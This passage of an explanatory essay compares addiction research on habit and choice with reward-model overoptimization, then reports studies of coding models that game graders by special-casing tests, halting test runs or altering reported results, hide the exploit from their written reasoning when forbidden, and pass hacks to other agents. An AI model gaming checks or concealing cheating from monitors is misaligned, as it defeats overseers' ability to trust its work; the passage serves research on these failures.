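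Yet either controller could make a rat keep taking a drug despite shocks. Suppose a dose is worth 3 to the rat, a shock is worth −2, and sitting in the cage is worth 0. A rat that plans perfectly will take the dose and the shock together, for a gain of 1. The animals in these punishment experiments likewise had little else to choose. To show that habit is responsible, an experimenter has to change the value of the drug, as in the devaluation tests.

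### What rats choose when they have a choice

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose between a lever that delivered an infusion of cocaine and one that delivered water sweetened with saccharin. Of the rats tested, 94% preferred the saccharin. Raising the cocaine dose did not reverse the preference, and rats whose cocaine intake had escalated over weeks of long daily sessions still tended to choose saccharin. Saccharin has no calories, so hunger is unlikely to explain the preference.

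Social contact had an even stronger effect. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between a drug (methamphetamine or heroin) and opening a door to spend time with another rat. The rats chose social contact almost every time, whatever the dose and however long they had gone without the drug. The researchers also scored rats for addiction-like behaviour, using tests similar to those of Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues, and rats with high scores chose social contact too. Some drug taking returned when the researchers delayed the contact or punished rats for choosing it, but a rat's addiction score did not predict how much.

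This is hard to explain if drug use is a habit beyond all control, because even the rats that seemed most addicted stopped taking drugs when they could press a lever for company instead. It is easier to explain if the rats overvalue drugs but still value company more. The experiments have their own bias, since few people addicted to heroin can get good company so immediately and reliably. The delay results suggest how much this difference matters.

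Rats can also become addicted without forming a fixed habit. In *Are Cocaine-Seeking "Habits" Necessary for the Development of Addiction-Like Behavior in Rats?*, Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2018) made rats solve a new puzzle every day to get cocaine. Because the puzzle kept changing, a stored value for one action was of little use, but the rats still became more motivated to get the drug and relapsed readily after a period without it.

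### Do human users still plan?

In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, Lee Hogarth (2020) makes the fullest case against the habit theory. He argues that dependent people plan to use drugs because they value them highly, especially when they feel bad. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Parallel goal-directed and habitual control of human drug-seeking*, Hogarth and Chase (2011) had smokers choose between keys that earned tobacco and keys that earned chocolate. The researchers then reduced the value of one reward by letting the smokers have their fill of it, and tested their choices without delivering either reward. Smokers chose the devalued reward less often. More dependent smokers chose tobacco more overall, but they were no less sensitive to the devaluation.

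Mood can change these choices quickly. In the studies that Manu reviews, inducing stress or a negative mood could cancel the effect of devaluing a drug. A habit theorist might say that stress shifts control to habit. One review that Manu cites reports more activity in habit circuits under stress, but it also reports that planning circuits remained largely intact. Hogarth argues instead that a bad mood makes the drug more valuable as a relief, and planning then favors taking it. Both explanations predict more drug taking under stress. To separate them, a study would need to test whether stressed users still respond when the drug stops providing relief.

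The strongest human evidence for habit comes from *Carrots and sticks fail to change behavior in cocaine addiction* (Ersche, Gillan and colleagues, 2016), which compared 72 people addicted to cocaine with 53 who were not. After long training on a computer task, the cocaine users were more likely to keep responding for rewards that no longer counted. They were also worse at learning to avoid shocks. The rewards were points, not cocaine, so the results suggest a general tendency but are weaker evidence of how these people obtain drugs. Poor learning or little interest in the task could also have caused some of the errors.

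Evidence from rodents doesn't support a simple shift to habit either. Manu cites Groman and colleagues (2019), who found that long-term methamphetamine use impaired both model-based and model-free learning. If both controllers get worse, an arbiter that compares their reliability could shift toward either one.

In *Misdeed of the need*, Keramati, Ahmed and Gutkin (2017) propose that a drug alters the body's needs, so that drug-related goals come to dominate the others. They think planning continues in the service of these goals, and that addiction is unlikely to involve a complete withdrawal of the goal-directed system. Rats do seem to regulate their cocaine levels. In experiments by Norman and Tsibulsky (2006), they sought cocaine only while its concentration in the body was between a lower and an upper threshold, and they waited longer between doses when each dose was larger. But drug seeking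 also increases over weeks of abstinence, when no cocaine is left in the body. Current drug levels can't explain this increase, so memory, cues or a more lasting change in need must be involved.

### How many users become dependent, and how many stop

Most people who try an addictive drug never become dependent on it, with nicotine as the exception. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a large survey of American adults to estimate how often first use leads to dependence in one paper and how often dependence remits in another.

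| | Users who become dependent in their lifetime | Dependent users who remit in their lifetime | Years until half have remitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 67.5% | 83.7% | 26 |
| Alcohol | 22.7% | 90.6% | 14 |
| Cocaine | 20.9% | 99.2% | 5 |
| Cannabis | 8.9% | 97.2% | 6 |

These figures probably make recovery look too easy. People who died of an overdose could not answer the survey, and people in prison or living on the street were much less likely to. Respondents also had to remember when their problems started and stopped, and the lifetime rates are projections. Even so, the remission rates are much higher than the phrase "chronic, relapsing brain disease" suggests. Clinics mainly see people who haven't managed to stop, so clinicians may get too bleak an impression.

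Many people recover without treatment. Kelly, Bergman and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence and pathways of recovery from drug and alcohol problems in the United States population*, surveyed adults who said they had once had a significant problem and no longer did. About 46% had used no treatment, medication or support group. Some of their problems were presumably milder than a clinical addiction. Heroin addiction among American soldiers in Vietnam was a more severe test. About a fifth of the enlisted men whom Lee Robins studied in the 1970s had been addicted there, and only about 5% of the addicted men became addicted again in the first year after their return. They had left behind the cheap heroin, the cues and the war at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much of their recovery came from breaking a habit and how much came from a better life.

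Manu argues that natural recovery would not happen if drug use were literally compulsive. That is true if "compulsive" means that no change of circumstances could affect the drug use, but few scientists now defend that claim. A person can have badly impaired control for five years and then recover. Half of the people dependent on cocaine take at least that long to recover.

### Paying people to stay off drugs

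Contingency management tests the effect of alternatives directly, by rewarding patients for each drug-free urine sample. *Incentives improve outcome in outpatient behavioral treatment of cocaine dependence* (Higgins, Budney and colleagues, 1994) reports a trial in which 40 cocaine-dependent adults received the same counselling, and half of them, chosen at random, could also earn vouchers for goods. The first clean sample earned $2.50, and each further one in a row earned $1.25 more than the last, with a $10 bonus for every three. A patient who gave three clean samples a week for 12 weeks would earn $997.50. A positive sample earned nothing and reset the next payment to $2.50, so a patient who lapsed after 29 clean samples in a row would lose a payment of $38.75 and return to the starting rate.

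Of the patients who could earn vouchers, 75% completed the 24-week programme, compared with 40% of the others. Their longest period of continuous abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.0 weeks for the others. Many patients had spent far more than $997.50 on cocaine and had lost things worth more than that because of it. The vouchers may have worked because they were immediate and certain, whereas the benefits of quitting arrive late and are hard to picture.

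The effect shrinks when the rewards end. *Long-term efficacy of contingency management treatment based on objective indices of abstinence* (Ginley, Pfund and colleagues, 2021) pooled 23 trials that tested patients again after the rewards had stopped, typically about six months later. The odds of abstinence were 22% higher than after other treatments. If half of the comparison patients were abstinent, about 55% of those who had received rewards would be. This modest benefit suggests that for many patients the drug had kept much of its value.

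Contingency management is strong evidence against complete loss of control, but it doesn't show whether inflated values or habit drives compulsive drug use. The result fits Redish's model, but an arbiter that normally favours habit might also return control to planning when a reward is at stake. A quarter of the voucher group dropped out, and the trial doesn't show whether those patients were acting on habit, valued cocaine more than the vouchers, or had problems that vouchers couldn't solve.

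### Where the dispute stands

Recent work has narrowed the disagreement. Manu reports that Heinz and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that people move one way, from planning into a compulsive state they cannot leave. They think habit in addiction varies by degree and that people can still modify it by thinking. Robbins's work with Everitt did much to establish the habit theory. He and his colleagues now describe compulsivity as a dimension along which people vary, and trace it to the interaction of planning and habit. On these views, a person could be more habitual than average and still respond to a good reason to stop.

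Manu goes further and calls addiction a result of "biased, yet conscious, choice". She follows the philosopher Hanna Pickard, who holds that addicted people have fragile agency, often favour short-term relief, and may use drugs to cope with trauma, poverty or mental illness. Manu's review, published in December 2025, presents no new experiment, and its evidence that control survives is stronger than its evidence that people choose consciously. For example, a rat that prefers company to heroin shows that drug seeking responds to alternatives, but that response needn't involve conscious thought.

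### A working arbiter with bad information

A drug habit that gains control through the uncertainty rule has not bypassed the brain's control system, though drug habits are often described that way. The arbiter compared two variances and selected the system with the smaller one. A habit would bypass the arbiter only if it drove behaviour while the arbiter was giving control to planning. To demonstrate that, researchers would need to record the arbitration signal in a drug user and find that it favoured planning while the user acted from habit. None of the punishment or choice experiments did this.

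The mice with strengthened orbitofrontal connections are closer to a case of tampering. Those connections end in the dorsal striatum, which is part of the switch that Redgrave and colleagues describe, and changing them changed which behaviour was selected. If the connections are part of the switch, dopamine stimulation altered the arbiter, but if they only carry a signal into it, the stimulation raised the salience of one competing behaviour without changing the selection rule. The anatomy doesn't establish which is correct. In either case, the change lasted, and ordinary learning about the shocks did not reverse it.

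For most users, the evidence suggests that the arbiter still works but receives inflated values for the drug and has few good alternatives to compare them with. That would explain why so many rats choose company over drugs, why a few hundred dollars in vouchers can help people who have lost much more, and why most dependent people eventually stop. It would also explain why these improvements are fragile. People can choose a better alternative while the drug's value stays inflated, so they can return to the drug if that alternative disappears. This account is less convincing for the minority who persist through severe harm, in whom weakened prefrontal control may also play a part.

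## What happens to a frozen reward model as optimization increases

A reward model can compare options correctly and still fail because some of the values it compares are inflated, as seems to happen with the arbiter in an addicted brain. To build a reward model for training a chatbot, developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a neural network to predict those preferences by scoring answers. Typically they then freeze the network and train the chatbot, or policy, to produce answers that score well.

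A frozen reward model was itself trained, but the policy cannot change its weights, so for the policy it is a hardwired arbiter. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the reward model's scores determine which one the user sees. In reinforcement learning, the scores determine which of the policy's behaviors are strengthened. An answer exploits the arbiter when it wins because of a feature the reward model overrates, such as length.

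### A gold model in place of people

To find out whether higher scores mean better answers, researchers would need people to judge huge numbers of answers at every stage of training. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against a frozen proxy and treated the gold score as the true reward.

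They measured optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimized policy from the starting policy. This is the logarithm of how many times as likely an answer has become, averaged over the new policy's answers. If every answer the new policy gives is 100 times as likely as before, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

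With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

In both formulas, α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β describes how fast errors in the proxy reduce that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

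The table works through the first formula with illustrative coefficients, α = 1 and two values of β.

| d | True reward, β = 0.1 | True reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 4.80 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

With β = 0.1, true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and by d = 10 the policy is no better than when it started. Halving β doubles both the peak reward and the value of d where it occurs. These numbers are far from the experiment's, since reaching d = 5 would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues saw best-of-n results start to fall within 10 nats, where d is about 3.2.

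With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning formula peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point for the same gain, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization in both methods.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In both methods β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed in reinforcement learning. More preference data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy gained less from optimization but did not exploit the proxy more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

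### Why the true score falls

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". Given 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. The larger pool gave the proxy more chances to overrate a bad answer.

But random error alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. The gold score then keeps rising, but half as fast as the proxy score. It falls only if the proxy gets worse as the policy changes. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error accounts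 for most of β.

The gold model also makes mistakes. When the proxy chose from 30,000 answers, it picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Most people would presumably disagree. The curves therefore show how far a small model departs from a larger one, and don't include the additional gap between the larger model and human intentions.

### Later tests of the curves

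Some newer training methods adjust the policy directly from preference data, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits results from these methods. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in true reward is better established than the exact formula.

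Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution. The gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithmic term, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting the proxy. Because the limit is logarithmic, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

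Tests of this rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, although log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M by only 40%. The tests used answers selected or reweighted from a fixed policy, so they don't show whether the rule holds for a policy that changes during training.

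In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and chose the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold judge. The reward models that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but those that answered immediately trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

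One policy trained with a tuned reasoning judge rose to a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the step-460 version. By then, a policy trained with an untuned version of the same judge was ahead, at 542. The tuned judge was more accurate on existing stories, but this had not made it safer to optimize against.

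The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less reliable because Raychev and colleagues trained them by different methods. The gold judge also answers immediately, so it may share some quirks with the judges that came out ahead. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

More optimization does not always do harm. In the control runs of *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), 600 steps of reinforcement learning against a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model did not change factual accuracy. Those runs included a KL penalty, so the optimization pressure may have been too mild to reach a peak.

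### Sudden failures in more capable agents

True reward changes gradually in the curves Gao and colleagues fitted, but it can also collapse suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed reward functions for simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and for the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward function, they trained agents with neural networks of different sizes.

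In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto a highway, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Agents with networks above a certain size kept the merging car stopped on the ramp. For example, suppose 20 cars travel at 50 mph, and letting another car merge would slow all 21 to 47 mph. If the merging car stays stopped instead, the average speed is 47.6 mph, so the proxy is higher even though that car never finishes its commute.

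True reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four of those cases. For the other four proxies, larger networks did not lower the true reward. One of these proxies rewarded Riverraid agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so the real game score rose too. The results also depended on how Pan and colleagues increased optimization. For another Riverraid proxy, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did.

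The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases where hacking occurred, so checking their correlation would seldom have given a warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

The researchers deliberately made these reward formulas flawed, so the results do not show how often a learned reward model fails abruptly. Some of the failures are also debatable. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both infections and restrictions low on average. This counts as a failure only because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the danger was visible.

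### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. Developers could optimize such a proxy without worry. A proxy is hackable if some policy earns more proxy reward than another but less true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must follow a fixed list of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because no list earns more proxy reward than another while being worth less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone, which is worth 1, and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth 2.

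The first proxy stops being safe if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on a random half of days, earns 0.5 a day from the proxy and has a true value of 0.5 a day. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns nothing from the proxy but has a true value of 1 a day. Because the proxy scores cleaning the kitchen the same as doing nothing, a robot that usually does nothing but has a small chance of cleaning the attic scores higher than one that always cleans the kitchen, even though its policy is worse.

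Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies includes all the small variations around some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy in the set exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The theorem is so restrictive because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so small changes in probability can break any tie. The result still holds when the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, because those sets also include small variations. With a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but language models choose words by probability, so their policies vary continuously.

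The theorem shows that a bad trade exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even for giving a low score to excellent behaviour that training would almost certainly never find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a looser definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimized policy has less true reward than the policy it started from. In the worked example with β = 0.1, that happens only beyond d = 10. A developer who stopped at d = 8 would have lost 36% of the peak gain without any reward hacking in this sense. The stricter definition is more useful for proving safety, and the looser one for deciding whether training was worth doing.

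### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues show that subtracting points for length, when a reward model overrates long answers, can shift optimization pressure to another bias. They call this failure reward bias substitution.

It can happen even though the repair doesn't change the other bias. Suppose length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 among the starting policy's answers, with a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers tend to contain more caveats. The reward model adds 0.8 points per unit of length and 0.6 per unit of confidence. In a simple model where the features are normally distributed and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, optimization shifts each feature's average by its own reward weight plus the correlation times the other feature's reward weight.

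| | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Length weight removed | −0.3 | +0.6 |

The reward for length limits how much confidence rises, because longer answers contain more caveats. Without that reward, confidence rises three times as much, although the weight on confidence is the same.

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They trained it by reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting of λ four times.

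| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not change by a statistically significant amount. Someone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the repair had worked.

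The penalty caused the damage, since the runs without it stayed at the starting level. It is less clear whether the shift towards confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, and pressure to be brief might harm factual answers in some other way, which would also count against the repair.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out this failure. Their four cases have the same reward model, repair and test data, and differ only in the starting policy. The repair succeeds cleanly in one case, and in another it succeeds but shifts a second bias. In the other two it lowers true reward, once by shifting optimization pressure and once by overcorrecting. Even perfect knowledge of the true reward on the test answers would not distinguish the cases, because the difference in outcome appears only in the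 answers the optimized policy produces.

A published method for removing length bias reduced the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 on a standard set of prompts. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, four of the repaired models tended to score shorter answers higher. In three of those four, this bias was stronger than the original bias for or against length. When one of the five models was used to choose the best of several answers to mathematics problems, the repair reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

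Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such repairs and found none that reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Twelve did report better true reward after optimization, so the survey does not show that most repairs fail. They recommend optimizing at least two different starting policies against the repaired model, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. The policies could still learn to exploit a feature that these tests don't measure.

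### What limits on optimization achieve and cost

If developers can't make the proxy safe, they can optimize it less. The usual method is a KL penalty, which subtracts points as the policy moves away from its starting point. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared training with and without one as a baseline for their own method, which adds a trained auditor. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

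| | Before reinforcement learning | No KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 |
| Summary length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 |
| Summary quality (overlap with reference summaries) | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 |

The penalty suppressed useful changes along with harmful ones. It removed about 41% of the added sycophancy, but also 26% of the gain in helpfulness. For summaries, it removed 40% of the added length and nearly half of a small gain in quality. Beigi and colleagues report only one penalty setting per model, so the figures do not show what the best trade-off would be.

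Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no more for the gold score than early stopping would have. The penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy but didn't change the gold score at any given distance from it. It did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and real progress. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

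Early stopping has no drawback in itself, but a developer needs to know when to stop, and the proxy keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. Stopping at the peak would have left the story-writing policy about 300 rating points higher, but finding that peak required a separate judge. Developers could have people rate a sample of answers at regular intervals, which takes far fewer ratings than having them supply every training score. This works well when the decline is gradual, but if it is sudden, the policy may have changed completely by the time the first bad sample appears.

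Another option is to periodically replace the frozen model with one trained on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, would add βd log k to the final true reward. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 7.4, the policy would gain nothing with a single frozen model and about 5.1 with four stages. They did not run this experiment, and they assume that each new model is as hard to exploit as the first. Each stage also needs new human judgments.

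Another weakness of any limit on KL divergence is that it restricts how much a policy changes on average, not how harmful the changes are. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 offers a chance to exploit the reward model with an answer that originally had a probability of one in a million. If the policy learns to give that answer every time, the divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts rises by only 0.014 nats.

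## Coding models that satisfy the grader without doing the task

A computer can run a program and check its output, so training on programming tasks seems to avoid the errors of a reward model. Many developers train coding models by reinforcement learning on such checks. The model writes a program, a grader runs it on inputs with known answers, and the model gets a reward if the outputs match.

Like a frozen reward model, the grader is a hardwired arbiter that determines which behaviour training strengthens. The learned components are the model's competing ways of writing a program, such as working out an algorithm or finding code that passes without solving the problem. Optimizing against a reward model often erodes quality gradually, but a program that exploits a gap in the tests gets a full score the first time.

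### One special-cased answer

Suppose a small model has to write a function that counts the prime numbers below any given number. The grader tests it on 10, 20 and 100, for which the right answers are 4, 8 and 25. Instead of computing the answers, a special-cased program can store those three and return 0 for every other input. It passes all three tests but returns 0 for 50, where the right answer is 15.

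Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, samples several programs for the same task and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It strengthens programs above the average and weakens those below it. Suppose the model writes 16 programs. Fifteen are honest attempts, of which three pass, and one is special-cased and also passes. The average reward is 4/16, or 0.25. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each program that passes gets +0.75 and each one that fails gets −0.25. The honest attempts then average

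(3 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25) / 15 = −0.05

while special-casing gets +0.75. Training makes special-casing more common even though three honest programs passed too.

This program would fail if it were tested on new random numbers every time, but models can satisfy the grader in other ways. Some stop the test run early, interfere with the comparison between outputs and answers, or change how the grader reports the results. Others copy a reference solution they were supposed to replace, or retrieve hidden answers.

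A program that special-cases the tests hijacks the arbiter, since the tests still run exactly as built. A program that changes the reported results is more like Eurisko's H59, which falsified credit records. Changing the results is tampering if the reporting software counts as part of the arbiter.

### Four models and a leaky grader

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models (Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B) on 1,461 hard problems from programming competitions. An answer could earn up to 5 points, 4 for passing the tests and 1 for the format of the model's written reasoning.

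The grader let submitted code interfere with the test run. A program could pass by ending the run before the grader recorded a failure, by faking the comparison with the right answer, or by changing the reported result. Hu and colleagues also built a strict grader that ran each program separately and compared its output with the right answer as text. They used it only to check the results, not in training. They counted a program as a hack if it contained one of the three exploits, passed the first grader and failed the strict one. They inspected 400 programs labelled this way, and all 400 were hacks.

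In one set of runs, the prompt described the exploits. All four models' pass rates rose on the leaky grader during training but stayed near zero on the strict one. In another set, the prompt did not mention hacking, but the models had already trained on invented documents about the testing software. Those documents described exploiting a grader as misaligned behaviour. All four models learned to hack anyway, although the smaller Qwen model started later and did it less often.

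In the runs with invented documents, both Qwen models also passed the strict grader on some tasks, mainly by writing the test answers into their programs. The strict grader used the same inputs as the leaky one, so it could not distinguish these programs from real solutions.

These problems were so hard for the four models that hacking was almost their only way to earn the 4 points. The results come from training under that condition, and hacking might spread more slowly among models that can often solve their tasks.

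### What prohibitions changed

Hu and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt that described the exploits. One asked the model to hack, one told it that its only goal was to pass, and one was neutral. Another told it not to hack, and the last added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack. The two prohibitions delayed and modestly reduced hacking but did not prevent it.

The likely reason is that the prompt prohibited hacks while training still rewarded them. A prohibition can make hacks rare at first, but training reinforces each one that occurs. Suppose it lowers the chance of a hack from 1% to 0.1% per program. With 16 programs per task, the share of tasks with at least one hack falls from about 15% to 1.6%, but one pass through 1,461 tasks would still include about 23 such tasks.

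The prompt's wording also changed what the models wrote in their reasoning before they hacked. Hu and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the reasoning behind each confirmed hack and judge whether it openly described the exploit. The table gives the percentage of hacks for which it did.

| | Asked to hack | Told only to pass | Neutral | Told not to hack | Told only misaligned AIs hack |
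|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.7 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 88.6 | 89.9 |

For three of the four models, plainly forbidding the hack almost eliminated open descriptions of it. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed most of the cheating by those models. Gemma usually described its hacks even when the prompt forbade them, so training against a prohibition does not always lead to concealment.

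Hu and colleagues also tested whether the smaller Qwen model could still recognize hacks. It identified the exploits correctly in multiple-choice questions, but when asked about its own possible use of an exploit, it more often described the exploit as a way to prevent hacking. Training with the strongest prohibition increased this tendency.

### How hacking spread between agents

Coding agents often work in teams and reuse one another's code. Hu and colleagues showed other models example programs written by their trained hackers, then gave those models new tasks. The receiving models were not trained further, so any hacking came from the examples. The table shows the percentage of the receiving models' programs that were confirmed hacks.

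| Receiving model | Altered reports, 3 examples | Altered reports, 10 examples | Early stopping, 3 examples | Early stopping, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 21.4 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 8.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

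Code that altered the test reports spread more easily, perhaps because it looked like ordinary testing code that a team would share. Some models may have scored low because they were too weak to understand the exploit, while a capable one such as GPT-5.5 may have declined to use it.

GPT-5.5 was more likely to hack tasks when it could try again. After a failed attempt, Hu and colleagues returned the error messages and let the model revise its program. Of the tasks it failed at first, it then hacked 14.5% with three examples of altered reports and 24.9% with ten. A safety test limited to first attempts would have missed these hacks.

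Hacking could also outlast the agent that started it. Hu and colleagues arranged models in chains, where each agent saw passing programs only from the agent before it. When hacks are rare, their share of passing programs multiplies at each step by

R = kθ / u

where k is the number of examples, θ is the chance that an agent copies a hack when one example contains it, and u is the agent's success rate without hacked examples. With k = 5, θ = 0.06 and u = 0.2, R is 1.5, so a 2% share of hacks becomes 3% and then 4.5%. If the tasks are easier and u is 0.6, R falls to 0.5 and the hacks die out, because honest programs crowd them out of the examples. In the experiments, hacks persisted in several chains on hard tasks. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more at later steps, and the code comments justifying the hack became more common and more persuasive.

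Hacking also spread through written plans. When the hacking Qwen model planned and Llama-3.3-70B wrote the code, Llama produced at least one hack on up to 40.9% of problems, although it had almost never copied hacks from code. Claude Opus 5 stayed below 3%. Several coordinating models that could see each agent's record of passed tests assigned work to the hacker more often than to an otherwise identical agent without the hacking training. The fixed grader's mistake could therefore affect a coordinator's choices even if the coordinator did not hack.

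Every model Hu and colleagues tested hacked less when asked to review its own code, though most still produced some hacks. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the program had passed the leaky grader.

### Stricter checks and a stronger model

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, had more success by repairing the grader. They trained a model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run heavy calculations on graphics chips. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to standard code, and an incorrect one scored 0.

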